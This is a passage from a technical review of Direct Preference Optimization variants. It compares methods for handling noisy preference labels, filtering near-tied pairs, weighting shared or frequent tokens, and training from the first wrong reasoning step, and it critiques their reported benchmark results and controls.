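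Cho and colleagues randomly swapped up to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the altered data, and compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The figures are percentage win rates on the Vicuna benchmark.

| Labels swapped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
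| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |

The Vicuna benchmark has only 80 prompts, and in a separate test PLC-DPO's score on it had a standard deviation of 7 points across random seeds, so the peak at 20% may be chance. Larger tests on two other datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, are more convincing. PLC-DPO roughly tied with DPO when the labels were clean (50.0% and 50.9%). With 30% of labels swapped, it won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same swapped labels. ROPO, which reduces the gradients of uncertain pairs and alternates between training and filtering, did nearly as well with swapped labels (69.3% and 68.7%) but won only 25.9% on clean Nectar-60k.

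Cho and colleagues tested something close to the coin-toss case. They replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, and chose the winner at random. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. However, the tied responses didn't necessarily have similar text, and PLC-DPO mostly didn't identify them as ties. In a model trained on the original data, the average tie weight was 0.094 for the tied pairs and 0.084 for the others. The average flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for the tied pairs and 0.127 for the others.

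The standardisation probably explains this. Once training is under way, the average margin is positive, so a pair with a margin of zero is below average, which the method treats as evidence of a flip. This could be a problem for near-identical pairs with correct labels, because their margins tend to grow slowly. If the apples pair's margin is one standard deviation below the average, then with the settings of the main experiments, and assuming the three cases start out equally likely, the weights are about 0.02 for clean, 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for tied. The blended loss would then train the model towards "14". It is unclear how often this happens, because the experiments do not separate pairs by textual overlap.

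FA-DPO gives each pair its own flip probability. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate it with a logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the model and their log-ratios, and they train this regression in alternation with the language model. If p is the model's probability that the labelled winner is better, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

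with a separate ε for every pair. At ε = 0.5 the gradient is zero, which is the right treatment for a pure coin toss, and above 0.5 it reverses. In principle this suits near-ties better than one flip rate for the whole dataset.

However, the tests included few near-ties. Xu and colleagues first removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 pairs. They then flipped labels with a logistic model that used the same kinds of features as their detector, so the detector already had roughly the right form. With 40% of labels flipped, a small Pythia model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% with DPO. The gain in win rate over the SFT model was smaller, from 64.4% with DPO to 69.8% with FA-DPO. Without added flips, the two methods' win rates were nearly equal.

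Kong and colleagues' method, PerpCorrect, corrects the labels before the main training begins. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower average probability to the tokens in a text. They train a stand-in model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels, then use it to compute the log-perplexity of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one for every pair in the noisy dataset. A large positive value suggests a wrong label. The method takes the clearest cases, swaps the labels that look wrong, adds these pairs to the stand-in model's training data, and repeats the process. It then fits two bell curves to the values, one for clean pairs and one for flipped pairs, and swaps the labels of every pair whose value falls on the flipped side of the point where the curves cross.

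This worked well on randomly flipped labels. On Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with improved chosen responses, Llama 2 7B reached a reward accuracy of 94.9% using this method with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 90.5% using robust DPO and 53.2% using DPO. Accuracy depended on the number of trusted pairs, rising from 81.4% with 10 to 95.4% with 50 in a separate test at the same noise rate.

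Near-identical pairs are harder for this method because perplexity averages over the whole text. If the stand-in model gives "12" twenty times the probability of "14" in the apples pair, and gives the two endings equal probability, the log-probabilities of the two responses differ by about 3. The method divides that difference by at least 12 tokens, so the log-perplexities differ by less than 0.25. The pair therefore ends up near the crossing point, where the method makes most of its mistakes, even if the model gives one answer a much higher probability.

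### Dropping close pairs

A simpler approach is to discard pairs whose responses have similar scores. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared five filters by training Gemma 2B with DPO on the 10,000 pairs that each filter selected from a pool of 264,000. The filters used response length, response quality, prompt diversity or a mixture of these. Only the team's own filter did at least as well as a random selection of 10,000 pairs on both benchmarks. It removed pairs with a score difference below 2 and then favoured pairs with highly rated chosen responses. A random selection of 100,000 pairs beat all five filters.

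This is modest support for dropping near-ties. The successful filter both removed near-ties and selected higher-quality chosen responses, so its gain over the other filters may have come from the better responses. The comparison with 100,000 pairs shows that a small filtered set can't replace a large unfiltered one, but it doesn't show whether removing near-ties from the large set would improve it.

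*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found larger gains. The researchers had a Llama model score responses from 0 to 9 and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs in each run. The best pairs had a score difference of 2 or 3, high absolute scores (8 or more), and a mix of responses from the model itself and from other models. Together these choices raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.46 points. The weaker results from smaller differences fit the coin-toss argument. Larger differences worked less well because very unequal pairs are too easy for the model to learn much from.

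However, He and colleagues also grouped prompts by how much the scores of five models' responses varied, and the prompts with low variance gave the best results, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They argue that such prompts teach finer distinctions. This result is compatible with their other finding, because five scores with a variance of 1.5, the cutoff for the low group, can still include two that differ by 3. Together, the findings suggest that closely matched responses are useful when the labels are accurate enough to show which is better.

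All of these filters use scores, so they would keep the apples pair if the scorer detected the wrong answer, whereas a filter on textual similarity would discard it. Filtering by CHES, which measures similarity inside the model, has a different rationale. Huang and Goyal's DCRM measure relates the reward gap to the distance between the two texts.

### Random flips and realistic errors

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, which does not reproduce noise concentrated in similar pairs. Random flips are also easier to correct, because correct labels on comparable pairs outnumber them. When errors follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern.

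Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated more realistic errors by having small language models and people under time pressure supply both the demonstrations for SFT and the comparisons for DPO. SFT still helped somewhat, but DPO did not improve the model further. This suggests that DPO can be fragile when judges can't reliably evaluate the responses, though the experiment tested difficult tasks rather than similar responses.

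PLC-DPO's ability to find wrong labels also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random, the average flip weight was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. When they flipped labels only on what they call hard pairs, at a 5% rate, the flip weight was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the rest, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the others. In this test, the flipped pairs got the higher weight only at the highest rate, 30%. They describe these flips as clear reversals rather than near-ties, so this isn't a direct test of coin-toss labels either.

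However, random flips probably exaggerate the harm from each wrong label. Choosing the worse response does little harm if it is only slightly worse. With Bradley–Terry labels, a pair whose rewards differ by 0.2 has a wrong label 45% of the time, for an average loss of 0.09 in reward. A pair whose rewards differ by 3 has a wrong label about 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.14. If an experimenter instead starts from correct labels and flips 20% of them at random, the average losses are 0.04 and 0.6. Nearly all the loss comes from pairs with a clear winner, where real annotators make the fewest mistakes.

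## The case that shared words are noise

A correct label identifies the better response, but not which words made it better. Several researchers have proposed that words found in both responses can't have decided the preference, so DPO would work better if those words counted for less. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*. They call text "ambiguous" if it is the same, or nearly the same in meaning, in both responses. They hypothesise that training on such text interferes with the model's learning, so their method, AAO, gives it less weight.

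### The argument from opposing gradients

Take a word that appears in both responses, such as "apples". Apart from the reference model's fixed probabilities, it contributes to the margin in proportion to

log P(word | chosen context) − log P(word | rejected context)

Training raises the first term and lowers the second. Li and colleagues argue that the two gradients conflict because both terms depend on the same parameters, and that the gradients nearly cancel when the contexts are similar. They conclude that it is hard for DPO to update the model at shared positions, which could slow training and weaken the model's ability to tell the two responses apart.

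The gradients of shared words do cancel, but that doesn't make the words noise. A shared word whose gradients cancel wastes a little computation but does no harm, so AAO could hardly gain from giving it less weight. Making "apples" more likely after "12" and less likely after "14" is also not a contradiction, since these are different conditional probabilities.

Shared words can do harm only when the cancellation is partial. In the earlier output-layer calculation, "apples" either lost 0.052 or gained 0.248 in the chosen response, depending on which context made it more predictable. A weight of zero on both copies would prevent the loss but also remove the gain. AAO's weights depend only on how closely two tokens match, so they can't distinguish these cases.

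Li and colleagues acknowledge that a more rigorous analysis is needed, ideally one that tracks the gradients of ambiguous content during training. In Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment, a longer shared ending lowered the chosen response's probability further, which is better evidence of harm than the cancellation argument.

### How AAO weights tokens

AAO compares each token's input embedding with the embedding of every token in the other response and keeps the best match. Li and colleagues print the score for token i as

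S(i) = max over j of [cos(i, j) − lowest cos(i, ·)] / [highest cos(i, ·) − lowest cos(i, ·)]

where j runs over the tokens of the other response. As printed, this can't work. At the best-matching j, the numerator equals the denominator, so every token scores 1, whether or not the other response contains anything like it. The accompanying prose describes a more sensible version, in which the lowest and highest values come from all the similarities between the two responses. That is probably what they intended. Under that version, any token with an exact match in the other response scores 1 and the rest score less.

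A small network reads the model's output logits and sets two thresholds, a and b, with a greater than b. The thresholds sort tokens into three groups:

| Score | Li and colleagues' name | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Above a | Ambiguous | (1 − S)² |
| Between b and a | Transitional | 1 |
| Below b | Key | 1 + S |

During training, a steep but smooth curve replaces the jumps at the thresholds, because the network can't learn from a jump. An exact match gets a weight of zero. With the printed formula, every token would get a weight of zero, so the DPO loss would stay at log 2 throughout. The weights for key tokens are also a little odd. The most distinctive token possible has a score of 0 and a weight of 1, while a token just below the lower threshold gets the largest weight.

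Even the corrected version goes wrong on the apples pair, because it ignores position. All twelve tokens of the chosen response, including the decisive "12", appear somewhere in the rejected one, so they get a weight of zero and "14" is the only token left in the margin. Training would push "14" down without directly pushing "12" up. If the embeddings of "14" and "12" are close enough, "14" loses most of its weight too.

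Two auxiliary losses are meant to help the network learn the thresholds. The first is the average cosine similarity between the weighted representations of the two responses' tokens. But multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so the weights cancel out in the cosine, and the loss as printed does almost nothing to help the network learn the thresholds.

The second auxiliary loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen response, which is the SFT loss. If its gradient reaches the language model, AAO is DPO with token weights plus a term that directly raises the chosen response's probability. Such terms change DPO's behaviour even without token weighting. In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation runs, the chosen log-probability consistently rose under methods that had one. Li and colleagues also found that DPO considerably lowered the model's confidence in its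 most probable token, while AAO largely prevented the drop. They attribute the difference to the ambiguous tokens, but an SFT term would tend to have the same effect.

### AAO's results

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, starting from both an instruction-tuned release of each model and a base version that they had first fine-tuned on dialogue. The baselines included both DPO with random token weights and SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Each cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score.

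| Starting model | DPO | Random weights | SimPO | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 22.45 / 26.0 | 19.07 / 25.4 | 27.45 / 30.6 | 28.36 / 41.0 |
| Llama instruct | 45.87 / 29.6 | 36.36 / 27.9 | 47.50 / 33.5 | 48.11 / 42.7 |
| Mistral base | 20.45 / 8.1 | 17.71 / 8.6 | 24.40 / 9.7 | 25.01 / 13.6 |
| Mistral instruct | 32.62 / 17.0 | 30.14 / 16.8 | 35.93 / 22.6 | 36.66 / 24.2 |

AAO has the best score in every row. Its 15-point gain over DPO on Arena-Hard, from 26.0 to 41.0, is very large for a change that added 0.4% to the training time. On AlpacaEval 2, though, AAO's length-corrected lead over SimPO is less than one point for all four models. With the Llama base model, the correction reduces the lead from 7.2 points to 0.9, so longer answers may account for much of the uncorrected lead. The Arena-Hard scores have no such correction, although Li and colleagues say AAO did not markedly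 lengthen responses. The table gives no error ranges. It also omits the starting models' scores, so readers can't tell from it whether DPO had lowered any of them.

Random weights scored 2.5 to 9.5 points below plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, so unequal weights don't help by themselves. But random weighting also stops the terms for a shared opening from cancelling as they do in plain DPO, unless matching tokens get matching weights. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the opening arbitrarily. A more informative control would be DPO plus the SFT term with all token weights left at 1, which the main table doesn't include.

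Li and colleagues also tried five other weighting curves on the Llama base model. Two kept AAO's general scheme but changed the weights of transitional tokens, and they scored 38.84 and 37.45 on Arena-Hard. The other three scored 29.45, 32.44 and 24.69, the last of which is below DPO. Most of the curves improved on DPO, which Li and colleagues count as support for their hypothesis. However, the choice of curve can move the Arena-Hard score by 16 points. If they chose the final curve using the same benchmarks, part of its lead comes from that selection.

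### Masking the most frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues use a much simpler rule, which doesn't require comparing the two responses. They noticed that a few very common token types make up most of the overlap between paired responses. In the HH-RLHF dialogue data, 69 types account for 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared within pairs. They count the shared tokens of each type as the smaller of its two counts in the pair, regardless of position, so even two quite different answers share words like "the" and commas if both contain them.

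The concentration is weaker in other data. In a set of UltraFeedback pairs with responses from Llama 3, the 50 or so most frequent types cover 36% to 41% of all tokens, depending on the tokeniser, and about half of the shared tokens. That half is still more than their frequency alone would predict. Random sets of types that cover 37.6% of all tokens contain about 37% of the shared tokens on average, while the frequent types contain 49%.

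Saini and colleagues tested whether shared tokens carry any preference signal. They edited HH-RLHF responses, used a fixed reward model, PairRM, to rank the edited pairs, and measured how often the rankings agreed with the original human labels.

| Text that PairRM ranked | Agreement with human label |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% |
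| Same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% |

Near-chance agreement is unsurprising when a response is reduced to commas and "the"s, because so little of the text remains. The comparison between the last two rows is more useful, because both kinds of editing damage the text, but removing frequent tokens damaged the ranking less. In a second test, Saini and colleagues measured how strongly each type leaned towards chosen or rejected responses in one set of pairs, then checked whether the lean recurred in another. The recurring lean was roughly four to five times as strong for the less frequent types, which supports the same conclusion.

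Both tests concern which words appear, but DPO trains the probability of each word in its context. Even if commas are unrelated to quality on average, a particular comma may be where one response starts to go wrong.

The method, ADPO, counts token types in the first 4,000 training pairs, chosen and rejected alike, and gives a weight of zero to every type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3, that is 50 types, mostly function words, punctuation, formatting marks and line breaks. The margin becomes

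margin = β × (sum of unmasked chosen tokens' log-ratios − sum of unmasked rejected tokens' log-ratios)

The masked tokens stay in the context that the model reads, and it can still predict them.

The mask also changes how much weight each pair gets. Suppose the unmasked tokens contribute 1 to a pair's margin and the masked ones 0.5. Plain DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of σ(−1.5), about 0.18, but ADPO gives it σ(−1), about 0.27. So when frequent words add to a pair's margin, masking them keeps the pair contributing to training for longer.

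A fixed mask list can remove the tokens that contain the error. The Qwen2.5 tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, and the mask that Saini and colleagues list for it in their UltraFeedback analysis includes the digits 0 to 5. That mask removes both "12" and "14" from the apples pair's margin. The unmasked words in the opening cancel as usual, so the method would train the model only on "apples", which has nothing to do with the error.

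Saini and colleagues tested ADPO on two instruction-tuned models. Each model generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model selected the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 49.72 ± 0.65 | 52.78 ± 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 52.1 ± 0.65 | 53.4 ± 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 8.43 ± 0.06 | 8.53 ± 0.06 |
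| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 50.43 ± 0.72 | 53.06 ± 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 34.9 ± 0.68 | 36.5 ± 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 7.66 ± 0.07 | 7.89 ± 0.07 |

Saini and colleagues call the ranges uncertainty estimates but don't define them further. If the ranges are standard errors, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 are clear, but those on Arena-Hard could still be due to chance. All three benchmarks use a judge model, so they would not easily show a problem like the masked digits.

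The ablations fit less well with the idea that frequent words are noise. On Llama 3, plain DPO scored 50.43 on AlpacaEval 2. Masking about 50 frequent types raised the score to 53.06, but masking only the 25 most frequent lowered it to 48.15, and masking 100 lowered it to 42.70. The 25 most frequent types contain more of the shared text than the next 25, so masking them alone should have produced much of the benefit. Instead, the score rose above plain DPO's only when the next 25 were also masked, a gain of almost 5 points over masking the first 25. Giving frequent types less weight, a milder version, scored 50.62, about the same as plain DPO. Because the improvement appears at about 50 types and reverses at 25 and 100, it may be partly due to chance or to tuning on the benchmark.

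Saini and colleagues also tried masking 50 random types, which gave 50.18. That control is weak because most of the vocabulary's more than 100,000 types are rare, so 50 random ones hardly occur in the data and the run was close to plain DPO. A fair comparison would mask random types that cover as many tokens as the frequent ones do. Saini and colleagues calculated that this takes about 20,900 types with Qwen's tokeniser, but they used those random sets only to count shared text, not to train a model. Their results therefore don't show whether dropping any third of the tokens from the margin would work as well.

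### Comparing gradients instead of words

AAO and ADPO both use a token's identity to determine whether it matters. GAW-PO, a method from Dutulescu and colleagues, instead compares gradients to test whether lowering the probability of each rejected token would also lower the probability of the chosen response.

1. For each pair, it adds up the gradients of the chosen tokens' log-probabilities, first dividing each by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Without this step, the few tokens that surprise the model would dominate the sum.
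2. It averages these sums over the whole dataset to get a second direction, which represents what chosen responses have in common.
3. It takes the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with both directions and keeps the larger one, s.
4. It gives the rejected token a weight of σ(−s / m), where m is the largest absolute value of s in that response. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

A rejected token whose gradient is unrelated to both directions gets a weight of 0.5. Tokens with aligned gradients get a lower weight, and tokens with opposed gradients get a higher one. In the apples pair, "apples" would probably get a low weight, since its gradients in the two contexts point in similar directions. The weight of "14" would probably be above 0.5. If "12" starts at a probability of 0.7 and "14" at 0.2, the inner product of their gradients in the output-layer model is about −0.37.

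Unlike AAO and ADPO, this method can weight the same word differently in different places. In one of Dutulescu and colleagues' examples, a rejected answer classifies several oxides, and "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. Computing a full gradient for every token would take far too much compute, so they measure gradients only in a small set of added parameters. The calculation still takes 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but its results can be reused for every later run on the same data.

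They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and factual questions. The average score was 39.86 for the SFT model, 41.02 for DPO and 41.99 for GAW-PO. GAW-PO's largest gains were in reasoning and code. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.76, below both DPO (33.26) and the SFT model (31.47).

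The average gain of 0.97 points is weak evidence about the effect of token weights, because GAW-PO trained with a learning rate five times DPO's. Dutulescu and colleagues then compared both methods at that higher rate over a range of β. They performed similarly at the larger values, including the 0.1 used in the main comparison. Their results differed when β was small, which lets the model move far from the reference model. DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and collapsed below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO scored 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any setting.

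Two controls at a β of 0.002 show that GAW-PO prevents collapse mostly by roughly halving the penalty on the rejected response, whatever words it contains. Giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average under GAW-PO, scored 45.73, and giving them random weights between 0 and 1 scored 44.46. The uniform weight also has GAW-PO's SFT-like effect on shared openings, because their tokens keep a net weight of about 0.51 (1 minus 0.489).

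The case for weighting tokens selectively rests on the remaining 2.09 points, and over half of them come from a single coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.35 and uniform weights scored 62.40. That gap looks fragile, because when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset-wide direction with the centres of two clusters of chosen gradients, the score dropped to 63.01, even though the weights still came from gradients. With four or eight clusters, it was back above 75. On the other ten benchmarks, GAW-PO leads uniform weights by an average of 1.0 point, a real but modest advantage in a setting that developers using plain DPO would avoid.

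### Estimating a reward for each token

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, define noise differently again. They assume that every token has its own reward and call a pair noisy if the chosen response's average token reward is no higher than the rejected one's. For two responses of n tokens each, whose token rewards lie within a range of width c and whose expected averages differ by D, their theorem reduces to

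P(noisy pair) ≤ exp(−n × D² / c²)

With 100 tokens and a difference of 0.2 between the average rewards, the limit is about 2% if c is 1 and 37% if c is 2. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that data becomes noisier as token rewards vary more. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and a higher limit doesn't imply more noise. After the theorem, they also write that a larger difference between the average rewards makes the data noisier, but the formula implies the opposite.

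Their remedy doesn't depend on the theorem. They estimate each token's reward by comparing two models, π+, which leans towards good responses, and π−, which leans towards bad ones:

r = log[π+(token) / π−(token)], limited to between −0.5 and 1.5

weight in the chosen response = e^r

weight in the rejected response = e^(−r)

Chosen tokens can therefore have weights from 0.61 to 4.48, and rejected tokens from 0.22 to 1.65. In the apples pair, "12" should get a large weight in the chosen response and "14" a large one in the rejected response, while "apples" should stay near 1 in both. The method also adds a correction to the margin, based on how far the model has moved from the reference model at each position. Removing this correction made little difference.

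This rule learns from shared text that π+ prefers, although papers on the subject often group it with methods that treat shared words as noise. A token in a shared opening has the same r in both responses, so its net coefficient is e^r − e^(−r), which is zero only when r is zero. At an r of 0.3, the coefficient is +0.61, so training pushes the token's probability up, whereas plain DPO would ignore the token.

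Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways: giving the original model opposite instructions ("You are a harmless Assistant" and its reverse), running SFT separately on the chosen and the rejected responses, and running DPO once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that the safety classifier Llama-Guard judged safe. PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset of safety preferences.

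| Method | Llama 2, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2, HH-RLHF | Mistral, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| Weights from instructions | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| Weights from SFT | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| Weights from DPO | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

Safety improved greatly, and helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the first column's setup, setting all weights to 1 brought the figure back to 74.9%, so the weights account for the gain. It is less clear that they work by picking out the right tokens. The two best versions each train two extra models on the same preference data, and the weights pass on what those models learned. Liu and colleagues don't compare this with plain DPO given the same total amount of training.

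Random weights brought the figure down to 21%. Liu and colleagues say they drew these weights from between the two limits for r, −0.5 and 1.5. Taken literally, that makes a quarter of the weights negative, and a negative weight trains a chosen token down or a rejected token up. These reversed signs may have caused much of the drop, so the result may not be strong evidence that accurate weights matter.

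The TIS-DPO paper also reports that during training on TL;DR summaries, the chosen response's reward rose under TIS-DPO but fell under DPO. However, the TIS-DPO curve shows a weighted reward and the DPO curve an unweighted one. A weighted sum can rise while the whole response becomes less probable, if a few heavily weighted tokens become more probable and many lightly weighted ones become less probable.

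### Comparisons by other researchers

Token-weighting methods have tended to do less well when other researchers tested them. In Dutulescu and colleagues' tests, AAO did not repeat its large gains over DPO. It averaged 40.52, above the SFT model but half a point below DPO. This was not a strict replication, because they fixed AAO's two thresholds at 0.6 and 0.3 instead of learning them and used benchmarks with answer keys instead of judge models. TIS-DPO averaged 41.34, a third of a point above DPO.

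Li and colleagues also ran TIS-DPO on HH-RLHF with newer models. With the Llama base model, TIS-DPO raised the share of harmless responses from DPO's 83.06% to 87.87%. With the instruction-tuned Mistral model, it lowered the share from DPO's 99.14% to 97.35%. These changes are small next to the jump from 56.7% to 92.6% in the original tests on the same dataset, but the newer models were much safer to begin with, which left far less room for improvement.

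Results for the same method can differ so much between papers that training settings probably matter more than token weights. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares several methods on a Llama 3 base model after SFT. The starting model scored 9.92 on Arena-Hard, and DPO raised the score to 38.54. TDPO, which adds a token-level penalty for moving away from the reference model, scored 12.09, and TI-DPO, which weights tokens by gradient size, scored 10.14. Scores this close to the starting model's suggest that these two runs barely trained it. In Saini and colleagues' tests, by contrast, TDPO roughly matched DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

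OTPO had the best Arena-Hard score of these, 46.31, and it gives more weight to tokens on which the two responses agree, the reverse of AAO's rule. When training started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, though, OTPO scored slightly below DPO, 52.60 against 53.98. *TD-DPO* (2026) tested masking directly and found that removing shared tokens from both sides of the loss lowered its method's score on resisting sycophancy from 92.31 to 87.91.

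## The case for training only from the point of divergence

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually contains correct steps, and ordinary DPO penalizes them along with the mistake. Several researchers therefore train only from the point where the chosen and rejected answers diverge. The argument for this is strongest in mathematics, tool use and structured output, where people can often identify the exact step, action or label that was wrong.

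Suppose the apples problem continues, and someone eats two of the apples.

- Chosen: "Three bags of four make 12 apples. 12 − 2 = 10."
- Rejected: "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 11."

The rejected answer's first step is correct, but its wording differs from the chosen answer's, so the two don't cancel and DPO pushes down the probability of "3 × 4 = 12". If the rejected answer went on to price the apples at $2 each, DPO would also push down the probability of "11 × 2 = 22", which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

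### Step-DPO

The approach starts with Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*. They argue that DPO has done little for long mathematical reasoning because models trained with it struggle to identify detailed errors in wrong answers. Their method finds the first wrong step, k, keeps the correct steps before it, and pairs the wrong step with a correct alternative:

margin = β × (log-ratio of correct step k − log-ratio of wrong step k)

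Both log-ratios are conditional on the problem and steps 1 to k − 1, and the loss excludes everything after step k. In the example, "3 × 4 = 12." becomes part of the prompt, "12 − 2 = 10." is the chosen response and "12 − 2 = 11." is the rejected one.

This is the ordinary DPO loss. The margin would be the same if both responses began with "3 × 4 = 12." and ended after the next step, because the copied opening would cancel. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point, describing Step-DPO as closer to a way of constructing data than to a new loss. Step-DPO changes training by replacing reworded correct steps with copied ones and dropping everything after the error.

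Lai and colleagues used about 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps to raise accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by nearly 3% for models with more than 70 billion parameters. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. They also found that correct reasoning steps written by the model worked better than those written by people or GPT-4, which the model was unlikely to produce, so part of the benefit may depend on the source of the chosen step.

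The name Step-DPO now covers more than one procedure. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a Step-DPO baseline that pairs reasoning chains that diverge at a given step. The steps are labeled by a process reward model, which scores each step individually.

### Scoring every step

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step but one and needs people or GPT-4 to find the error. Full-Step-DPO keeps whole solutions and weights the gradient of each step by its score r, which lies between 0 and 1:

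weight in the chosen solution = e^(γr) / (sum of e^(γr) over its steps)

weight in the rejected solution = e^(−γr) / (sum of e^(−γr) over its steps)

Steps therefore get more weight in chosen solutions if they score high and in rejected solutions if they score low. The scores come from a process reward model trained on 32 sampled solutions per problem. To save computation, every step of a solution is labeled 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct step in a failed solution gets the same label as the error, the problem Step-DPO was meant to fix. The reward model can tell correct steps from errors only because similar correct steps also appear in successful solutions.

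The weights are also fairly even. With γ at 0.5, as in the main experiments, no step can have more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times the weight of another in the same solution. Because the weights in each solution sum to 1, each step in a ten-step solution gets about a tenth of the weight it would get in ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues say the method becomes ordinary DPO as γ approaches zero, but by their formula it becomes DPO with each solution's gradient divided by its number of steps. Some of the gain may come from this length correction, but they report that accuracy falls when γ is too low or too high, which suggests that the scores help as well.

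Each cell gives accuracy on MATH, then on GSM8K.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

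Step-DPO beats DPO by a wide margin for three of the four models, but mostly because DPO made those models so much worse. On average, Step-DPO scores only 0.7 points higher than the starting models. On DeepSeekMath, the only model that DPO did not harm, Step-DPO scores 1.2 points higher than DPO on MATH and 0.7 points lower on GSM8K. On two harder test sets, Step-DPO lowered the starting model's accuracy in five of eight comparisons, while Full-Step-DPO raised it in seven. These sets have only 272 and 385 problems.

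These results show that training on single steps can avoid a collapse. They are weaker evidence that penalising correct steps caused the collapse, because Step-DPO also trains on much shorter responses and on different data.

### Copied steps and reworded steps

When the chosen and rejected responses start with identically worded correct steps before the error, those steps cancel in the DPO loss, so masking them should change little. An experiment supports the argument about penalised steps only if it changes how training treats the correct steps that don't cancel, which are those that are worded differently or come after the first difference.

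*Marco-o1 v2* tests masking only on text that is identical in both responses, since its mask covers the trunk shared by both paths through a solution tree. The experiment added four changes to the training of a Llama 3.1 8B model, one at a time: shorter chosen paths, conservative DPO, an SFT loss on the chosen response, and finally the mask.

| Benchmark | SFT model | Plain DPO | All changes except the mask | With the mask |
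|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 51.4 | 41.8 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 12.4 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Instructions, Chinese | 69.2 | 5.7 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Instructions, English | 76.6 | 6.3 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Instructions, other languages | 79.1 | 6.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 |

The mask raised four scores and lowered three. Most of the recovery from plain DPO came before the mask was added, and the plain DPO model's worst fault was that it often never reached an answer. Still, the gains on MATH and Blocksworld are larger than cancellation in the DPO loss would predict. They may be ordinary variation between runs, or the SFT loss may explain them. Its terms for the trunk do not cancel, so if the mask covered that loss too, it would have stopped the model from imitating the trunk.

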